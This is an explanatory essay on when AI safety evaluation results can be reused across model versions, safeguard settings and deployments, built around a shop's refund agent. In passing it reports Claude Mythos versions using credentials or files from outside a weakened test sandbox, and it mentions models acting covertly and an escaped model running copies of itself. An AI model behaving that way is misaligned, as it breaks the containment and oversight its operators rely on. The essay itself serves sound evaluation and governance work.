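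If the tool can send money to anyone, the new model would probably fail the comparison for loss of control and cyberattacks. A model that escaped human control could use the tool to rent computers and run copies of itself, and an attacker could have the model buy stolen passwords. The reference model could do neither unless somebody gave it a way to pay. If the new model failed, the developer would have to arrange the outside evaluations it had hoped to avoid. The model might still pass for manipulation, because the comparison is separate for each risk.

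If the tool can only refund a shop's own orders, to the card the customer used, up to $100, it seems unlikely to create a new route to a catastrophe. The developer could reasonably call the new model similarly safe, but that conclusion would cover only systemic risks. An agent that pays thousands of dishonest claims could ruin the shop, and this harm would fall far short of what the chapter means by a systemic risk, so the shop would still need its own test.

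The developer can't avoid the problem by giving the reference model the same payment tool and showing that the two models then behave alike. The assessment found the reference acceptable *without* the tool, and both models could be equally dangerous with it.

A developer that wants the exemption has an incentive to foresee little. The words "materially" and "reasonably" give it a lot of discretion, and few people outside the AI Office will see its reasons. CSET criticises the chapter for this lack of transparency, since developers publish summaries only under limited conditions. The shop can ask the developer for documentation under another chapter of the Code, and should normally receive it within 14 days. In the Future of Life Institute's overview, the categories listed for the standard form include the model's exact identity, technical specifications and approved uses, but not safety test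 results.

### References that nobody fully assessed

The weakest reuse rule allows a model that was on the market before the chapter appeared to serve as a reference even if it never had a full assessment.

There is a case for letting developers compare new models with old ones they have not reassessed. Millions of people had used some of those old models by July 2025, and a new model that is no more capable may add little to the risks the public already faces. It would also have been impractical for every developer to reassess its old models first.

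But an absence of known disasters is informative only if someone would have noticed a problem and traced it to the model. Testing at the time was also patchy. CSET cites a review in which fewer than half of the AI companies reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. An old model may have no written risk scenarios, which could leave a developer with nothing to compare against when it has to show that its new model creates no materially different ones. Less testing of the old model also means less evidence that it is unsafe.

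The damage is limited because the new model can't score materially higher than the old one. The drafters named OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models of mid-2025, and today's leading models are far more capable. The exemption is therefore useful mainly for smaller and cheaper models. These can still matter, especially if they come with tools that nobody connected to the old ones. The 2027 deadline should also lead to better assessments of old models that are still on sale, but the chapter doesn't require a better assessment for a model to serve as a reference.

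Comparisons could also form a chain. Suppose a developer compares its second model with the first, its third with the second, and so on, disregarding a 1-point gain each time. After five comparisons, the newest model could be 5 points ahead of the only one that outsiders examined. The chapter doesn't make clear whether a model that skipped the outside evaluation can itself become a reference. A careful developer would avoid the problem by comparing every new model with the one that had the complete assessment.

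### How developers reuse results

Developers regularly apply results from one version of a model to another. In three recent cases, the versions differed in their safeguards, amount of computing power or stage of training.

#### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. They are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Fable is available to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Earlier pairs followed the same pattern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls them two configurations of one model. When it announced Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos and concluded that Fable's would be similar because the underlying model was the same.

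That is reasonable for a propensity that comes from the weights. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an environment meant to isolate the model. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The 3.1% figure is probably a good guide to Fable 5.2, despite the different name. Applying the Mythos 5 figure to Mythos 5.2 because the names are similar would have overstated the rate by a factor of more than 12.

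Results that depend on the safeguards can't be shared in this way. When Fable's filters block a cybersecurity request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests. A Fable customer may receive replies from three models. The filters also change between releases. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, although Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust. A shop that had measured how often Fable 5.1 blocked honest customers' requests would need to repeat the measurement for Fable 5.2.

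Some capability results carry over in only one direction. If Mythos can't complete a hacking task even with looser safeguards, Fable probably can't either. But if Mythos can complete it, someone has to test whether Fable's filters block the task.

Anthropic also reuses much of its reasoning. According to the newsletter thezvi, Anthropic wrote its case that Mythos 5.2 poses a low risk of misaligned behaviour as a list of changes to the previous case. The model has become better at acting covertly, but Anthropic doesn't think it has improved enough to invalidate the first of eight main claims. Improved capabilities weaken two others, and Anthropic considers the remaining five unchanged. Anthropic still reaches the same conclusion because it thinks the earlier argument had more support than it needed.

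This format makes it easy to see what is new. But according to the newsletter, Anthropic could keep relying on an argument for too long by dismissing one small change after another. Occasionally redoing the assessment from scratch would help, as would keeping a running total of how much each claim has weakened since the first version.

#### One model with more computing power

GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 with a setting that uses more computing power to run several lines of work in parallel. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro's. OpenAI tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed.

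Biochemistry was one such case. OpenAI was measuring how much the new models improved on GPT-5.4 Thinking, which scored 30.97%. GPT-5.5 scored 32.32%, a gain of 1.35 points, but Pro scored 39.26%. Using GPT-5.5's result for Pro would have understated Pro's score by almost 7 points and made its improvement look about a sixth of its real size. Both gains were still far below the 30% jump that OpenAI had decided in advance would require further investigation.

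The extra computing power changed the conclusion on another test, which covers practical knowledge that is needed to make a biological weapon and is hard to find in writing. GPT-5.5 scored below the experts' 80% when OpenAI left refusals out of its score, while Pro scored 81.67%. A record stating that "the model performs below expert level" would have been true of GPT-5.5 but not of Pro, even though they have the same weights.

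OpenAI didn't test GPT-5.5 Pro on a set of hacking puzzles because GPT-5.5 had already reached the top of the scale. That was a sound reason, since Pro's extra computing power couldn't have raised the score much.

*GPT 5.5*, a review in thezvi, accepts the use of proxies in most cases but points out that the comparisons leave out GPT-5.4 Pro. Readers therefore can't tell how much of GPT-5.5 Pro's lead over GPT-5.4 Thinking comes from the new model and how much from the extra computing power. The shop would have the same difficulty if it bought a new model and switched on longer reasoning in the same week.

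#### Tests of a version that never went on sale

Outside testers often have to start before a model is finished. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested an early version of Mythos 5.2. According to thezvi, this version was better at AI research and development than the one Anthropic released. METR thought it unlikely that the early version could fully automate Anthropic's AI research.

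If an early version of a model can't do a task, a weaker released version probably can't either. This inference requires knowing which version is stronger at that particular task, since an early version might be better at research and worse at hacking. It also doesn't work for propensities, because the last stages of training can make a model either more or less willing to misbehave.

If testers have an early version that is *weaker* than the final one, their reassuring results may be out of date before anyone reads them. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 between April 2 and 9, 2026. According to OpenAI's card, they differed slightly from the released model. SecureBio planned to repeat the tests on the final version, which is the right response and takes much less work than designing the tests did.

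Testers can sometimes avoid this problem by testing the final version. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited reasoning. At the start of its report, METR listed this access and disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. A record of a test on an early version should be just as clear. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports an estimate that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours half the time. Anyone who quotes that figure should include the words "early version", because METR's estimate applies only to that version.

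### Reusing evidence without reusing permission

The developers in these cases mostly reused evidence and then made a new decision about each product. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) makes this a rule for companies that deploy AI agents. A company may reuse earlier assessments and evidence after checking that they are current and cover the new use, but it may not reuse the authorisation to deploy.

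Under the framework, a deployment needs three things: evidence that the technology works, permission under the law, contracts and company policy, and an accountable person's decision to accept the remaining risk. Having one doesn't establish the others. For example, a perfect test result can't show that a contract allows the agent to see customer records, or that anyone has accepted the risk of its mistakes.

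The framework rates an agent's authority from level 0 to level 4. At level 0, the agent only finds and presents information, and at level 1 it can recommend an action. At level 2, it can act if a person approves each important step. At level 3, it acts alone within fixed limits, and at level 4 it coordinates broader work under supervision. A shop's refund agent is at level 2 if a clerk must approve every payment. If the shop removes the clerk, the agent moves to level 3. Much of the old evidence about its accuracy may still apply, but somebody has to decide whether that accuracy is enough when nobody checks the payments.

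Cuneo and colleagues illustrate the rule with an imaginary bank that wants an assistant to explain customers' bills and pay them. They rate the bank's existing payment service "sufficient" for its current job but "not yet demonstrated" for use by the assistant, because nobody has tested the connection between the two. If the bank later adds a new source of bills, it can reuse its evidence about approvals and payments as long as the payment route hasn't changed. It must test the new source for planted instructions and privacy problems before the assistant may use it. If the bank wants the assistant to manage investments, it may be able to reuse its identity checks and logging, but it needs new tests and a new authorisation.

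They also recommend keeping a record each time someone reuses evidence. The record should include where the evidence came from, the assumptions behind it, what has changed, what the company retested, and what would make the evidence expire. These records would help the shop find every agent that relied on a faulty test.

Cuneo and colleagues acknowledge that no real company has tried the framework, and the bank in their example is fictional. A busy manager might also approve every new deployment without reading the evidence, which would make the separate authorisation a formality. Still, the rule adds little work, because a decision takes far less time than a test. It also prevents the common mistake of treating approval of a small trial as permission for something much larger.

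### A procedure for the refund agent

The shop can combine these rules into a procedure for each old result that it wants to use.

1. Find out exactly what the testers ran. If the record doesn't identify the model version, the setup and the scoring rule, measure again.
2. List the differences between the test and the present use, and check whether any expiry condition has come true.
3. Write down how each difference could change the result. If nobody can think of a plausible way, or if the differences could only make the agent safer than the result suggests, reuse it.
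4. If a difference might matter, but the test covered the same kinds of request, run a bridging test. Decide beforehand how much worse a result would be acceptable.
5. Measure again if the bridging test fails, if the agent now receives a kind of request that the test left out, or if failures would be both serious and hard to notice. If that costs too much, restore the old condition.
6. Have a named manager decide what the agent may do, whichever kind of evidence the shop ends up with.

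The table shows how this applies to some of the shop's results. The last row is a hypothetical case in which the shop has tested its agent for data leaks and then fine-tuned the model.

| Old result | What has changed | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The model applies a written refund policy correctly in chat | It is now part of an agent, and the logs show that the policy reaches every call that needs it | Reuse |
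| The model refuses most dishonest claims in chat | It can now pay them | Bridging test |
| The agent decides 1% of typed complaints wrongly | The payment limit has risen from $100 to $250 | Bridging test that includes claims for larger sums |
| The agent decides 1% of typed complaints wrongly | Some complaints now include photographs | Measure again for those complaints, or send them to staff |
| The agent leaked no customer data in 300 trials | The shop has fine-tuned the model, which can weaken its safety training | Measure again, because customers may never report a leak |

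It will often be unclear whether to reuse a result or run a bridging test, and a rough calculation can help. Suppose the model's developer releases a minor update, and the shop thinks there is a 5% chance that the update has raised the agent's error rate from 1% to 3%. With 10,000 claims a week and an average loss of $60 per error, the extra errors would cost $12,000 a week. Staff who review 200 claims a week might take two weeks to notice, and the shop would lose $24,000 in that time. The expected loss from skipping the test is 5% of that, or $1,200. If a bridging test costs $500 and would usually detect the increase, the shop should run it.

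This calculation isn't suitable for data leaks, which may go unreported, so the shop should test for those again after any change that could plausibly matter.

Suppose the agent passes every test and still gets about 1% of its decisions wrong. That evidence would be consistent with the manager raising the payment limit to $250, or with keeping it at $100 because the shop has had a bad year and can't afford the larger losses.
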